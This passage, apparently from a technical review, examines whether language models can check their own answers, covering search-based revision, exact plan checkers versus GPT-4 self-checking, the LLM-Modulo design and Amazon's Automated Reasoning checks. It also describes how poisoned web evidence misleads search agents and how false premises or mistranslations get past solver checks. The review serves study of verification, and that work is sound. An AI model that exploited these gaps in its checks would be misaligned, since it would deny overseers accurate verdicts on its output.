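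These figures need caution because Zhang's runs used different prompts and length limits, and the surviving records do not cover all of them. The starting score of 17 percent is also very low for school arithmetic, so the second attempt may partly have made up for a poor first prompt.

*Reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, already reconsider their answers as they work. According to *First Try Matters* (2025), this rarely changes the outcome. Across eight such models, usually less than 2 percent of the reflections turned a wrong answer into a correct one. Adding a round of correction after the model has answered seems to help only sometimes. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that reasoning models gained little from added self-correction and took much longer. In Zhang's data, Phi-4-reasoning-plus fixed 27 wrong GSM8K answers and made 31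 correct ones wrong, although about half of its first attempts had run out of space before the reasoning was complete. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, gained 6.5 points on the same test.

Models may struggle to correct an answer partly because it is their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) shows that models often correct a mistake in someone else's text but miss the identical mistake in their own output. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average rate of 64.5 percent for this blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training, and recommends reviewing a text in a fresh session. CRITIC works in one session but labels the draft a "proposed answer", which may help a little.

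Newer models also do well with feedback from tools. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated problems into a logic language and a solver ran the resulting programs. When the models could revise their programs after seeing the solver's output, average accuracy rose from 54.6 to 78.0 percent, and reasoning models benefited most. The baseline allowed no revision, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. When the models had to approve their own results, more than a third of the results DeepSeek V3 accepted were wrong.

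The broad claim in Huang and colleagues' title has therefore not held up, since current models can correct their reasoning on some tasks, especially those where the answer is easy to check. Their warning about answer keys still applies. Models can also still change correct answers to wrong ones, which matters more as their first answers become more accurate. Gou and colleagues' result also still holds for facts that a model never learned. For example, the model could not have found out who took over in September 2021 by rereading its draft about Hertfordshire.

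### When the search result is wrong or the model misreads it

CRITIC can fail even when the search works. One question was about the city where the Tennessee Volunteers' football conference is based. The draft correctly gave Birmingham, Alabama, and a search confirmed it. The model then rejected the draft as an answer to a different question and changed the answer to Knoxville, where the team plays.

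The misreading is harder to notice when the revised answer is scored as correct. Gou and colleagues present one such case as a success. The question asked for a screenwriter of the film *Evolution* who also co-wrote a film with Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. The model changed its answer from David Diamond to David Weissman, which matched the answer key. But the search results named both men as writers of both films, so the first answer was just as correct. In its critique, the model had called for a "major revision" that the evidence did not support.

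A draft can also lead the model to repeat a wrong answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) recorded wrong answers that models had given from memory and put them back into the conversation with passages containing the correct answer. When the wrong answer appeared as the model's own confident earlier reply, the accuracy of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano was 16.1 points lower than with the same passages and no earlier reply. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, it was 32.9 points lower. CRITIC also shows the model its draft before the evidence, so it could have the same effect.

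In a second experiment, Pagadala and colleagues let two models search for themselves. The models often did not open the page with the answer, even when it was the first result. Putting the decisive passage in the prompt raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with a passage that did not settle the question. CRITIC's controller avoids this problem by opening the top page itself, but a 400-character extract can easily leave out the line that matters. When the model checked how many track and field titles Americans won at the 1904 Olympics, five searches returned only general lines about the Games. The model withdrew its draft answer of 22 (the correct number was 21) and replied that it did not know. The scoring also counted that reply as wrong, although a user would probably prefer it to a false number.

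The evidence can be false, outdated or about something else. Suppose the online shop's website still has an old page that promises refunds for 60 days. A model that checks the headphone reply by searching the site could find this page, approve the refund after 38 days and cite the page as support. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested search agents for this kind of confusion by adding documents that were entirely true but answered a slightly different question. The agents' accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by as much as 17.3 points.

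More searching corrects such errors only if the model uses what it finds. In all 100 test runs in *DRNOISE* (2026), research agents encountered a false summary and retrieved at least one record that supported the truth. Many still returned the false value, sometimes after seeing evidence that explicitly refuted it. Models can also introduce their own errors while reading. According to *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), GPT-5.1 made up facts in 32 percent of its runs on tasks involving a shop's administration pages.

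*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) found that agents seldom looked for independent confirmation after adopting planted misinformation. Among those that did find it and had instructions to watch for unreliable sources, 81.8 percent recovered from the crudest false evidence, but only 66.7 percent recovered from more sophisticated kinds.

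## Planning puzzles: an exact plan checker against the model as its own checker

In planning puzzles, an ordinary program can determine whether a plan reaches its goal, whereas search results can be outdated and a model can misread them. Researchers can therefore compare the same model's results with no checker, with itself as the checker and with an exact checker.

### How a program checks a plan

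Blocksworld is a standard puzzle in planning research. A hand moves blocks one at a time until the stacks match a goal. Researchers write the rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which states for each action what has to be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) prints the complete rules, which in ordinary words are:

| Action | What has to be true | What changes |
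|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table; the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y has nothing on it | X is on Y; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on it; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y has nothing on it |

One problem in *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (2025) starts with a blue block on top of an orange one, and a red and a yellow block on the table. The goal is to have orange on top of blue. The plan to check begins like this:

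1. Unstack blue from orange.
2. Stack orange on blue.

The checker keeps a list of facts about the blocks and updates it after every action. Step 1 meets its conditions, since blue has nothing on it and the hand is empty. The hand is now holding blue, but step 2 requires it to be holding orange, so the checker rejects the plan there and can report which condition failed. A working plan would put blue on the table first, then pick up orange and stack it. If every step passes, the checker compares its list with the goal, because a plan can follow every rule and still leave the blocks in the wrong place.

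Most of the experiments below used a checker called VAL, which accepts every plan that works and no others. This holds only if the PDDL file is correct. For example, if the file left out the condition that the hand must be empty, VAL would accept plans that no real hand could carry out.

### GPT-4 as its own checker

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4 on 100 random Blocksworld problems in three setups. In the first, GPT-4's first plan was final. In the second, GPT-4 also judged each plan, and the controller sent any objections back to it with a request for a new plan. The third setup used the same loop, but VAL, an exact plan checker, judged the plans. Both loops ended when the checker approved a plan or after 15 rounds.

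| Checker | Correct final plans | Wrong plans approved | Runs that ended without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | (60 went out unchecked) | – |
| GPT-4 itself | 55 | 38 | 8 |
| VAL | 88 | 0 | 12 |

GPT-4 approved 92 plans, of which 38 (41 percent) were wrong. With VAL as the checker, 12 problems got no answer, but no wrong plan was approved. Where a wrong action could do serious harm, avoiding wrong plans matters more than the difference between 55 and 88 problems solved. Valmeekam and colleagues also note that some of the improvement from 40 to 55 may come from the extra attempts.

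GPT-4 approved 84 percent of the wrong final plans (38 of 45), but that figure overstates how often it approved bad drafts. The loop stops at the first approval, so most of the bad drafts that GPT-4 rejected never became final plans and aren't counted in that figure. An average run took 3.48 rounds, so GPT-4 rejected about 250 drafts in total. But each bad draft gives the checker another chance to make a mistake. If a checker misses 20 percent of bad drafts and the model writes five in a row, the checker has a 67 percent chance of approving at least one.

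The researchers also varied the amount of detail in VAL's feedback, testing each level on 50 problems. GPT-4 solved 37 when the feedback was only that its plan was wrong, 43 when it also included the first error, and 43 when it listed all the errors. They concluded that detail made little difference, but it's hard to tell from so few problems.

### Guessing until a plan passes

A follow-up by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, added three more puzzles. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but gives the actions and conditions misleading names. GPT-4 tried 100 problems of each kind, and these are the percentages it solved:

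| Puzzle | First answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Exact checker reports first error | Exact checker, 15 fresh guesses | Exact checker, 25 fresh guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

GPT-4 did worse on three of the four puzzles when it checked its own answers, mostly because it rejected correct ones. When the researchers tested it separately as a checker, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. In the Game of 24, it sometimes worked out that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

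In the last two columns, the model got no feedback. The controller kept resending the original question until the exact checker accepted an answer, a method called *generate-and-test*. The model has to be right only once, because the checker rejects every wrong guess. Without the checker, the extra guesses helped very little. Taking the most common of 15 answers solved 6, 14, 42 and 4 percent of the problems.

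In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, GPT-4 solved 60 percent of the puzzles when the exact checker reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87 percent when it also reported the first error. This doesn't fit very well with their conclusion that the content of the feedback hardly matters.

### Why the loop can end without an answer

A sound checker can reject a bad plan, but it can't make the model think of a good one. If each guess has a chance *p* of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* guesses is right is

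1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

GPT-4 solved 40 percent of Blocksworld problems with one guess, 68 percent with 15 guesses and 72 percent with 25. If it had a 40 percent chance on every problem, 15 guesses would have solved nearly all of them. But the 40 percent was an average over problems that it solved easily and others that it almost never solved, and extra guesses help little with the hard ones.

A goal can also be impossible, in which case VAL will correctly reject every plan and the loop will run to its limit unless the model recognises that no plan exists. Models have been poor at this. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, added an impossible condition to the goals of 100 Blocksworld problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, identified 27 percent as unsolvable and wrote a complete plan for 54 percent. A checker that reads one plan at a time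 can't prove that no plan exists, though a dedicated program sometimes can. So when the loop reaches its limit, the controller can't determine whether the goal is impossible or the model failed to find a plan. It can hand the task to a person or an ordinary planning program, but it should not release the last draft, which the checker rejected.

### LLM-Modulo: models propose and outside critics decide

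*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general design based on this kind of loop. A language model suggests a plan, several outside critics examine it, and a controller combines their objections into the next prompt. *Hard critics* check questions with definite answers, such as whether the actions are possible in that order or whether the plan stays within a budget. *Soft critics*, which can be language models, judge qualities such as style. The controller releases a plan only if every hard critic accepts it, so a poor soft critic may let through a clumsy plan but not one that breaks a hard rule.

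The model also translates plans into the format that each critic reads, helps write the PDDL rules, and can suggest which critics a task needs. Human experts review the rules once for each type of task, and users fill in missing details of their request. Nobody coaches the model between attempts, because this would take time and a person who keeps prompting may steer the model to the right answer without noticing.

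These jobs reintroduce some circularity, since even a flawless critic can give a wrong result if the model makes a mistake in a rule or a translation. The controller can at least execute the translated plan, so that the critic has approved the exact plan that runs.

In an earlier experiment with VAL as the critic, the model solved 82 percent of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70 percent of Logistics problems, which involve delivering packages. It solved only about 10 percent of Mystery Blocksworld problems, because it rarely proposed a plausible plan. Kambhampati and colleagues also describe a travel-planning test on which GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded only 0.7 percent of the time with the best earlier prompting methods. Adding critics for budgets and other constraints raised its success rate about sixfold, but most of its plans still failed.

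### What reasoning models changed

The claim in the LLM-Modulo paper's title, that language models can't plan, is now out of date. The paper argued that they retrieve text resembling what they have seen and do not reason, so they should not benefit from checking a plan being easier than finding one. Later in 2024, o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Its success rate fell to 52.8 percent on the Mystery versions and 23.6 percent on 110 longer problems that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved all 600 short problems in about an eighth of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds.

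Newer models can handle much larger puzzles. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. A later version of the paper includes a 2026 model. The models could not use tools, and VAL checked every plan.

| Solver | All tasks (360) | All tasks, names replaced by random strings | Blocksworld (45) |
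|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 |
| Scorpion Maidu, best ordinary planner | 234 | 234 | 29 |

Random names don't affect an ordinary planner, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks with them. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld despite the names, so it may have drawn on what it had learned about that puzzle. It never recognised four of the other domains, yet did almost as well on them as it had with the original names. Smaller models are still far behind. On PlanBench, which includes the 600 problems used to test o1-preview, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid plan in 25.6 percent of its attempts and Qwen3-32B in 57.1 percent, according to *ARBOR* (2026).

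Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks. A better generator reaches an acceptable plan sooner and more often, but an application still needs something to catch the failures. The LLM-Modulo design is therefore still useful, even though the argument for it has weakened.

Acting step by step is harder for models than writing out a plan. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 50 tasks, ten of them unsolvable. The best setup solved 78 percent of the solvable tasks when it could submit a complete plan, but at most 40 percent when it had to act through tools. The agents could have written a plan first and then carried it out, but they often acted without looking at the current state, and an action whose conditions did not hold ended the attempt. A controller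 that checked each action beforehand could have let the agents try again in many of these cases. The systems recognised fewer than 10 percent of the unsolvable tasks.

### Checking one action at a time

GPT-4 may have judged plans poorly in 2023 largely because its instructions included no set procedure for checking them. It received the rules and a plan and had to decide whether the plan worked. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a procedure much like VAL's. For each action, the model had to look up the conditions, check whether they held, and write down the new state.

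On problems with three to five blocks, this raised accuracy from 49.8 to 85.5 percent. Having the model check each plan five times and taking a majority vote raised accuracy to 89.3 percent, close to the 91.5 percent reached with VAL. The procedure accounted for most of the gain. On problems with up to seven blocks, the model improved from about 56 to 79.5 percent with the full instructions, but only to 57.5 percent with a general request to reason through the plan.

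The method was less reliable on harder problems. On test problems with up to seven blocks, self-checking scored 13 points lower than checking with VAL, and wrong approvals were still the model's most common error. On a version of Mystery Blocksworld, self-checking with a vote reached 37.8 percent and VAL 37.3 percent. A better checker would not have helped there because the model did not produce enough good plans. Bohnet and colleagues saw similar gains with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but none on Blocksworld with the smaller Gemma 2.

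All of these models date from 2024. Current reasoning models can probably keep track of the blocks more accurately, and some already correct their own answers well on logic puzzles that are easy to check. It is less clear whether they can reliably check their own long plans. Corrêa and colleagues left the checking to VAL, so their scores don't measure how many bad plans Gemini 3.1 Pro would have approved. In the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, adding a critic did not improve a ReAct agent, but their models included the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and stronger ones might make better use of a critic.

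### Tasks without an exact checker

Most real tasks don't come with a PDDL file, and Bohnet and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect an exact checker for most planning tasks of interest. This is one reason they worked on self-checking. Where an exact checker does exist, an ordinary planner may solve the whole problem much more efficiently, as Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge. Blocksworld is useful for measuring checkers, although solving it doesn't require a language model.

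They reply that a program can often check parts of a task exactly. For a holiday, it can add up the prices and check that the train arrives before the concert starts, but not whether the traveller will enjoy the music. For the headphone refund, it can compare the dates and the amount, but it can't check whether the apology sounds sincere. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to NASA's mission planning, where each reviewer can say only that they have no objection from their own point of view.

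This seems right, and partial checks are much better than none, but they guarantee only what somebody thought to check. For example, a travel plan can stay within budget and have workable connections, but still book a wheelchair user into a hotel without a lift.

Using an approximate checker as if it were exact is riskier. In *Verify2Act* (2026), a model that reads images and text proposes plans for a robot, a second model predicts what each plan will do, and a critic judges the prediction. With the prediction model built for this system, the share of correct plans rose from 93 to 100 percent. With another prediction model, 38 percent of the plans did not pass within the retry limit, and the robot carried them out anyway. Those plans succeeded 67 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the plans the critic approved.

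## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: a model translates and a solver decides

Blocksworld has a complete set of formal rules, but a company's refund policy is usually a few pages of ordinary English. Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon's AI service Bedrock, use language models to translate both the policy and each chatbot reply into the same logic. A *solver*, an ordinary program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, then tests the reply against the rules. AWS's claim that these tools were "not guessing or predicting accuracy", made in its preview announcement *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), is true of the solver but not of the language models that prepare its input.

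### From a policy document to tested rules

A developer uploads the policy, and a language model extracts variables and rules from it. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, each variable has a name, a type such as a whole number or true/false, and a description in plain English. Most rules should have an if-then form. Suppose the online shop gives refunds for 30 days but never on clearance items. Its rules might look like this, where `=>` means "if the first part is true, so is the second":

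```
(=> (and (<= orderAgeDays 30) (not isClearance)) refundAllowed)
(=> (> orderAgeDays 30) (not refundAllowed))
(=> isClearance (not refundAllowed))
```

Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), most of them at AWS, published the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and An, Bayless and colleagues give more detail in a later version. The system splits a long document into passages and has a model formalize each one. If the result isn't valid code, the model gets the error message and tries again. The system then merges variables with similar wording, so it could wrongly combine an order date with a delivery date. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, more than most people would want to check by hand.

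The developer can read the rules as logic or as English sentences. The English is built from fixed templates, so it doesn't add another model's mistakes. A report links each rule to the source sentences that support it. The developer can also write test questions with the expected result, or have the solver generate cases from the rules and judge whether each could really happen. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces a workflow that works out which changes a policy needs to pass its tests. This saves effort, but if the developer entered a wrong expected result, the workflow could change a correct rule to match it.

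An and colleagues tried the process on Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions. The model turned the general statement into a rule without exceptions, so for a test passenger who had been denied boarding, one rule granted the refund and another refused it. The solver found the contradiction, and a person could then correct the rule. Other problems required someone to decide what the policy meant, such as whether passengers who took a flight despite a five-hour delay can still claim a refund. The revision took several hours of work.

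### One refund policy and four replies

When the chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the exchange into *premises*, the facts the answer depends on, and *claims*, the statements to check. Suppose a customer writes that her headphones arrived 12 days ago and were not on clearance, and the bot promises a refund. The premises are `orderAgeDays = 12` and `isClearance = false`, and the claim is `refundAllowed = true`. The solver searches for a case in which the premises and all the rules hold but the claim is false. The first rule excludes every such case, so the finding is VALID.

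If the headphones arrived 38 days ago, the same promise is INVALID. The solver can't find any case in which the promise is true. An order that is 38 days old and gets no refund satisfies all three rules, so it is a counterexample. The finding includes the second rule, so the controller can send that rule to the chatbot and ask for a new reply.

Suppose the customer mentions the 12 days but not whether the headphones were on clearance. The promise is true in one case and false in the other, so the finding is SATISFIABLE and includes an example of each. The bot could ask her which is true, or it could reply that she can have a refund unless the headphones were on clearance.

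A reply can also be ambiguous. For example, the customer may have ordered regular-price headphones 33 days ago and received them 28 days ago, while the shop has described `orderAgeDays` only as "age of the order". Three models translate the exchange independently. Each translation's confidence score is the share of translations that imply the same if-then statement, so if two models enter 33 and one enters 28, the scores are 2/3 and 1/3. The solver compares the translations by meaning, so "more than 30" and "not 30 or less" count as agreement. By default all three have to agree, so the finding here is TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS and includes the competing readings. The shop can prevent this in future by changing the description to "full days since delivery".

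### What the application does with a finding

The feature reports findings but does not block anything. The controller has to turn each finding into a verdict, and AWS recommends these actions:

| Finding | Meaning | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The claims follow from the premises and rules | Release the reply and log the supporting rules |
| INVALID | The claims contradict the rules | Rewrite with the rules as feedback; block if repeated attempts fail |
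| SATISFIABLE | The claims are true only under further conditions | Add the conditions, ask the user, or release with a caveat |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict each other or the rules, or the rules conflict | Check the input, then the policy |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The translations disagree | Ask the user or improve the variable descriptions |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The input exceeds a processing limit | Shorten the input or simplify the policy |
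| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text does not fit the variables | Add variables, or filter out the text if it is off-topic |

One reply can produce several findings. The sample code in AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* uses the most severe finding as the overall result, but ranks NO_TRANSLATIONS as less severe than VALID. Suppose the bot correctly promises a refund and adds that a courier will collect the headphones today. The policy has no variable for couriers, so the courier promise goes unchecked and the overall result is still VALID. AWS tells developers to look at the untranslated parts separately.

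A developer can also skip the checks by accident. With two of Amazon's interfaces, a request that lacks the right tags goes through unchecked and returns no error. The only sign is a usage count of zero in the response.

### An exact solver with a translated question

The solver can find answers that models miss. In one of An and colleagues' examples, a senior citizen with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot replies that this isn't enough. Admission costs $37.50, less 40 percent for seniors, plus a $10 processing fee and 10 percent tax, which comes to $35.75. Visitors can also buy credit at 60 cents per dollar of admission, but using it reduces the senior discount to 25 percent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's reply correct. The solver found that the senior could pay $35.34 by using $15 of credit.

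Even here, the result depends on the translation. The park's policy applies the tax to "the final expense", which is interpreted in the example as what the visitor pays, $32.125 before tax. If it means the admission fee of $38.125, the total after the credit is $35.94 and the chatbot was right. The solver would do the arithmetic correctly either way, but it cannot determine which meaning the park intended.

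Some circularity remains because, although the model that wrote the reply no longer judges it, other language models write the rules and decide what the reply claims. AWS describes the solver's step as mathematically sound and acknowledges that the translation before it may contain errors. If the rules or claims are mistranslated, the solver can reason correctly from them and still reach the wrong verdict on the reply.

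The premises can also be false. A customer whose order is 38 days old can write that it arrived 12 days ago, and the checks will then return VALID for a promise to refund her. To prevent this, the shop has to include the date from its order record and make sure it overrides the customer's claim. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives a similar example, in which a student with a fake doctor's note may get approval to hand in homework late because the policy has no variable for fake notes. The checks also don't protect against prompt injection, so AWS advises developers to add a separate filter.

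### What the 99 percent figure measures

AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and made much the same claim in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). A customer could easily conclude that the feature recognises 99 of every 100 correct replies. Neither announcement defines the figure. The research paper also reports more than 99 percent, but for a measure that its authors call soundness:

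soundness = 1 − (faulty answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

Soundness here is a rate, and a checker that approved nothing would score 100 percent. A system can score 99 percent and still approve faulty answers, whereas a sound checker like VAL never approves one.

The researchers used ConditionalQA, a set of questions about documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They tested 377 correct answers and 186 faulty ones. They made most of the faulty answers by removing a condition, reversing the claim or combining contradictory conditions. A model wrote the rules for each document, and nobody corrected them. Each checker judged every answer three times, for 1,689 decisions per checker.

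They compared Amazon's system with model judges and several published methods. These included SelfCheckGPT, which is the technique behind NeMo Guardrails' hallucination check, and LINC, an earlier system that also translates text into logic.

| Checker | Faulty answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Faulty share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations agree | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (14.9%) | 5.6% |
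| Amazon, two of three agree | 14 (2.5%) | 191 (16.9%) | 6.8% |
| Amazon, one translation | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28.0%) | 7.8% |
| LINC | 1 (0.2%) | 75 (6.6%) | 1.3% |
| Three model judgments agree | 30 (5.4%) | 366 (32.4%) | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 49 (8.8%) | 622 (55.0%) | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 (21.1%) | 976 (86.3%) | 10.8% |

Amazon's system approved 10 faulty answers in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4 percent. A controller that releases only VALID replies would block the 85.1 percent of correct answers that the system failed to confirm (the false positive rate) and release 1.8 percent of the faulty ones (the false negative rate). The paper calls an approved faulty answer a "false positive", so it gives 1.8 percent as the false positive rate. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4 percent for Amazon's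 system and 83.8 percent for SelfCheckGPT.

The system's high soundness comes largely from approving so few answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking approved almost four times as many, and the faulty share of its approvals was only slightly higher, at 7.3 percent compared with 5.6 percent for the system. Even that difference is uncertain, because each answer went through the system three times and the 10 faulty approvals may involve as few as four different answers.

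An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that, in a bank, wrongly telling a customer that she qualifies for an interest-free loan does more harm than holding back a correct reply, which the chatbot can revise or a person can handle. This is reasonable for a business that has the staff and time to deal with the held-back replies. A check with three translations takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, and each revised reply must be checked again.

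Correcting the rules made the system more accurate on 62 test items about Ryanair's policy. With the original rules, it approved 2 of 18 faulty answers and 11 of 44 correct ones. With the corrected rules, it approved none of the faulty answers and 20 of the correct ones. However, the researchers had used some of the tests while correcting the rules. The sample is also small enough that a checker that lets through 15 percent of faulty answers would still have about a one in twenty chance of catching all 18.

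The researchers acknowledge that using constructed errors is another reason for caution. A real chatbot might misread an exception or invent a plausible condition, and such mistakes could be harder to detect than a reversed claim.

### What agreement between translators shows

Requiring three translations to agree reduced the faulty approvals from 27 to 10. Comparing translations works best when one model makes a mistake that the others don't, or when the models interpret an ambiguous sentence differently. The requirement also reduced the number of correct answers that the system confirmed, from 317 to 169. Some of those losses probably came from harmless differences, such as one model including a premise that another left out.

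Agreement among the three models can't show that the rules are right, because they all translate into the same variables and the solver applies the same rules to each translation. If the shop's policy model has 60 days where the document has 30, three perfect translations will lead to the same wrong approval. Some of the 10 faulty approvals may have happened this way, since nobody had corrected the rules.

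The three models can also agree on a mistake, because they read the same sentence and the same variable descriptions. If they all miss a vaguely worded refund promise, the confidence score will still be 1.0.

### Rewriting a reply until the solver approves it

A chatbot can use the system's findings to revise a rejected answer. An and colleagues tested this on policies from six businesses, after people had corrected the rules. A model revised each rejected answer with the finding as feedback. The share of VALID answers rose from 9 to 46 percent after three rounds, mostly because the model added conditions that SATISFIABLE answers had left out. Within five rounds, 83.3 percent of INVALID answers and 68.8 percent of SATISFIABLE ones became VALID. Only 24.6 percent of ambiguous answers did, and none of the IMPOSSIBLE ones. Ambiguous and IMPOSSIBLE answers often require a change to the policy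 model, which a chatbot can't make by rewording its reply.

These results measure approval by the same system that gave the feedback. The researchers also ran up to ten rounds on the ConditionalQA answers and had other judges assess the final versions. Amazon's system approved 123 of these, but three model judgments agreed in rejecting about 53 of the 123, based on the paper's definition of soundness. Many of these rejections may be mistaken, because model judges had also rejected most correct answers in the main test.

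Fourteen of the questions provide clearer evidence, because human annotators had marked them as unanswerable from the documents. After the revisions, Amazon's system approved an answer to only one of them. When model judges gave the feedback instead, a single judge approved answers to all 14, and judges approved answers to 9 when three judgments had to agree.

### Independent evidence on translation errors

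In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett of Stanford University studied a task close to Amazon's. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, translate the logic back into English, and translate that English into logic again. A solver compared the two logical versions. Without repairs, the two versions matched for only 44.7 to 66.2 percent of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. A mismatch does not prove that the original translation was wrong, because the error may have occurred in one of the later translations.

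The researchers then had a model find the faulty step and correct it. When the same model did all the work, the match rate rose to between 77.9 and 85.7 percent. GPT-5.2 nearly always identified the first translation as the faulty step, partly because its instructions were to examine that step first. When Claude found the faults and GPT-5.2 repaired them, the two versions matched for 90.7 percent of the traffic rules and 94.7 percent of the wildlife rules.

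Even when the two versions of a rule match, they may not have the right meaning. A separate language model found signs of changed meaning in about 16 percent of the rules whose versions matched, although Amrollahi and colleagues consider this measure noisy. If the first translation drops a condition, the English made from it will lack that condition too, and the final translation will match the first. Amazon's method avoids this problem because its translators all work from the original text, but they can still leave out the same condition. The rules that were hard to repair often had exceptions, nested conditions or limits that depended on another fact, much like the Ryanair exceptions.

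Valid code is weak evidence of a correct translation. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) evaluated translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean accepted 87.2 percent of the translations from the researchers' own agent, but only 57.7 percent also had the right meaning. Feeding Lean's error messages back to the model raised both figures, but nearly half of the additional translations that Lean accepted had the wrong meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes a mistranslation of the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum. The mistranslation states only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high. Lean accepts this statement, which is trivially true because the second point can be the same as the first.

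Small logical mistakes can also survive testing. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists several types, including swapped connectives, missing negations, omitted statements and reversed conditions. Suppose a model reverses the shop's first rule, so that it reads "if a refund is allowed, the order is at most 30 days old and not on clearance". The solver will still reject every refund after 38 days, so a developer who tests only late orders won't notice the mistake. But the solver can no longer confirm a refund after 12 days, because no rule now implies that the refund is allowed. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents a checker for tool calls, cites a method for finding wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged.

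Sometimes there is no single correct translation. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which compares several candidate translations much as Amazon's system does, removed 48.43 percent of the examples in existing test sets because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. It reached 96.4 and 100 percent accuracy on two strictly filtered sets. In its work on laws, the main obstacle was missing vocabulary, which Amazon's system reports as NO_TRANSLATIONS.

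A check that uses no model to interpret the sentence can also choose the wrong reading. *FOL-Proof* (2026) used fixed grammatical rules to judge translations by language models. Of 3,000 translations in one test, 1,288 were malformed, which a program can detect easily. The checker wrongly accepted ten of the rest, all of which followed one of two sentence patterns. In five of the ten, the grammar allowed the reading that the checker accepted, but speakers would not normally have meant it.

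Specific examples can expose some of these mistakes. In *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, a model generates specific examples of a problem and a solver checks whether the general translation agrees with them. For the refund policy, orders aged 12, 30, 31 and 38 days would expose both a reversed rule and a limit wrongly set to 60 days. Someone who knows the policy still has to provide or approve the expected answers, because the model may also misread the policy when it produces them.

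## LeanGuard: fixed rules decide every tool call

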